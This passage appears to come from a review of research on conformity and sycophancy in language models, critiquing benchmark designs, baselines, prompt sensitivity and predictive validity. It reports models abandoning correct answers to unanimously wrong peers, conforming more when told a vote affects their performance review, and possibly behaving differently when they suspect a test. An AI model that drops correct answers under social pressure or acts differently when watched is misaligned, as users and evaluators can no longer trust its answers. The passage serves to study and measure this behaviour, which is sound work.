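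Four of the six models were more likely to vote with the others when the ballot carried names. GPT-5.1 wasn't one of them, but it conformed much more when the prompt said the vote would count in its performance review. Five models responded this way. Five also conformed more when the others had seen the room and noted its wall color and lighting, so most models seem open to both kinds of influence.

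Going along with other people's tastes in a shared room isn't a mistake. The review, like the names, gives no information about which fruit would look better, so its effect points to normative influence. But a model might also be playing the part of an office worker and predicting how that worker would vote. Bito and colleagues, who ran the experiment, repeated each prompt 120 times, mostly at a temperature of 0 or 0.1. Repeats at such low temperatures are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than 120 different questions would.

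They also found that two additions to the prompt changed Llama-3.1-70B's internal activations in different directions in the earlier layers. One addition made the ballot public, and the other gave the peers extra information. This may mean that the model handles the two kinds of influence differently, but adding any two unrelated sentences might produce the same result.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also use these terms, linking words that a model often used to informational influence and words it never used to normative influence, but only as labels for the two settings. A word can be a good choice even if a model didn't produce it in 100 attempts, so a model that adopts it may just be accepting a useful suggestion.

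An experimenter could learn how much normative influence affects factual answers by varying both whether the ballot is named and how often the peers have been right. If a named ballot made a model more likely to follow peers who were usually wrong, inference from the peers' answers would be a poor explanation for the increase.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

A single conformity rate is not a valid measure of social robustness, because it either combines good and bad answer changes or leaves one kind out. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, found that nine of 40 answer changes flagged by another benchmark, SycEval, were valid corrections. Qu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting harmful and beneficial revisions separately, and they conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a mixed group, six unanimously wrong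 peers raised the rate of harmful revisions from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six unanimously right peers raised the rate of beneficial revisions only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

The choice of baseline may explain much of this difference. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the group already favored the right answer. Switching to six peers who were all right was therefore a smaller change than switching to six who were all wrong.

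Hu and Qu used the same pool of questions but also measured what happened when the prompt only asked the models to double-check:

| Condition | Harmful revisions | Beneficial revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Double-check, no peers | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six named peers, all wrong | 66.8% | – |
| Six named peers, all right | – | 63.4% |
| Increase | 56.5 points | 55.8 points |

By this comparison, the models were about equally easy to mislead and to correct. The comparison is inexact because Hu and Qu tested two additional models and always chose the most tempting wrong answer. But it shows that a claim that models are "easier to mislead" needs a neutral baseline.

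Neither rate includes changes from one wrong answer to another. When the peers were unanimously wrong, the models changed 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to the peers' wrong answer. These changes don't affect accuracy, but they turn several different mistakes into a false consensus.

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that a revision can be harmful only if the first answer was right, so a filter meant to block harmful revisions would have to detect whether it was. Signals such as a model's confidence or internal activations distinguished right from wrong first answers with scores between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adjusting the activations changed how often models revised but reduced harmful and beneficial revisions together. A peer's track record could add information that the model's confidence lacks, but the peers in this study had no records.

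### Prompts, formats and scripted peers

Small details of a prompt can reverse a benchmark's findings. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited SycEval, which had found that models give in more often when a user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. At the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, only the early objections named an alternative answer. When the later objections also named an alternative, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

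Adding a suggested answer to a later objection raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful revision from 18.5% to 43.5%, but the rate for Qwen3-4B, a newer model of similar size, stayed near zero (2.0% without an answer and 1.0% with one). Each figure is based on only 42 questions, and the objections came from a user, not a peer. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that every small model reacts to a suggested answer as strongly as Hu and Qu's did.

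Gupta and colleagues then moved the instruction about how to format the answer from the objection to the question. On the same 36 questions, the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in rose by 19.0 points, while Qwen3-4B's fell by 7.8 points. If a benchmark uses only one template, readers could mistake this kind of sensitivity for a difference in robustness.

Multiple-choice questions make revisions easy to score, but they don't let a model test a peer's code or adopt part of its plan. *CONCAT* (2026) criticizes conformity studies for relying on unanimous groups or controlled opposition, when real agents give a mix of answers. Live and scripted peers can also affect a model differently, as they did when Buyl and colleagues tested small talk.

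Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Six identical lines before a quiz question are unlike ordinary work, and a model that suspects a test might become more cautious or might play along. Hu and Qu doubt that this is the main cause of their results, because the effect was about as large when the wrong answer appeared in a corrupted log. But that prompt could be just as easy to recognize as a test. A better check would be to place the same disagreement in a long, realistic task and see whether the model responds the same way.

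### Do the scores predict anything else?

If two benchmarks measure the same trait, they should rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks of capabilities and safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. One measure of bias had more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

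All these tasks had a single turn, and conformity wasn't among the concepts, so the study is only a warning for peer benchmarks. No published study appears to have checked whether conformity scores on one peer benchmark predict scores on another. A small comparison is possible because Qu and colleagues and Hu and Qu tested four of the same models on the same pool of questions. These are the rates of harmful revision when six lines all gave the same wrong answer:

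| Model | Named peers, Qu and colleagues | Numbered people, Hu and Qu | No speaker, Hu and Qu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 60.9% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 77.8% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 51.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 48.5% | 42.0% |

Between the first two columns, Qwen's rate falls by 35 points and Gemma's rises by 30, although the model faces six unanimously wrong peers in both. The models rank in the same order with named peers as with no speaker, but in a different order with numbered people. With only four models, the match could be a coincidence. If it held for many more, a score on such a test would measure little beyond how a model reacts to any answer in its prompt.

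Harder questions also raise conformity, as *LLMs Trust Their Own* found, so scores from benchmarks with different questions are hard to compare.

No published study appears to link a model's conformity score to its behavior in a deployed multi-agent system. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues for judging agent evaluations by their predictive validity, meaning how well models' ranks on a test predict their ranks outside it. It proposes ways to measure this but leaves the necessary experiments to future work.

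A simulation by Hu comes closest. Using measurements of individual agents, Hu calculated that a group would tend to reach the right answer if more than about 36% to 39% of its members, depending on the model, started with it. The simulated groups did change from mostly failing to mostly succeeding near that threshold. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly wrong reached a correct consensus at most 32% of the time, compared with at least 71% for groups that started mostly right.

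Hu didn't fit the calculation to these groups, so it was a real prediction. But the groups answered the same kind of quiz questions as the individual agents, and assuming that the most common first answer wins might have predicted the outcome about as well. Hu calls the model illustrative.

A developer could run a stronger test by putting several models in the same role in a real system and tracing the system's errors. If the models with high conformity scores also passed on other agents' mistakes most often, the scores would be useful for choosing between models.

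### The controls a benchmark needs

A sound benchmark needs at least these conditions:

| Condition | Error it rules out |
|---|---|
| Ask again with nothing added | Counting changes that would have happened anyway |
| Add neutral text of similar length | Mistaking disruption for influence |
| Show the peers' answer with no speaker | Crediting peers with the effect of the answer itself |
| Include peers who are right and peers who are wrong, whether the model was right or wrong at first | Rewarding stubbornness or copying |
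| Keep the peers' current answer but change their record | Mistaking deference to everyone for use of the record |
| Vary reliability and rapport separately, with past answers marked right or wrong | Mistaking trust in agreeable peers for trust in accurate ones |
| State whether the peers worked independently or copied, and test both | Penalizing a model for a reasonable assumption about how much their agreement is worth |
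| Repeat the test with different wording and with the options hidden | Mistaking a reaction to one template for a general trait |

Suppose a model gives up 10% of its correct answers when the experimenter asks again, 15% after neutral text, and 40% after a wrong answer attributed to no one. It gives up 55% when peers with a good record give that wrong answer and 30% when peers with a bad record do. The 55% alone would make the model look highly conformist. The controls show that it gives up many answers even without peers, but also that the rate is 25 points higher when peers have a good record than when they have a bad one. Another model might give up 55% regardless of the peers' record, and only comparing the rates for good and bad records would distinguish the two models.

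That comparison still doesn't show whether 25 points is the right amount. The benchmark could show this only if it scored the model against the revisions that Bayes' rule supports, instead of treating every lost correct answer as a failure.
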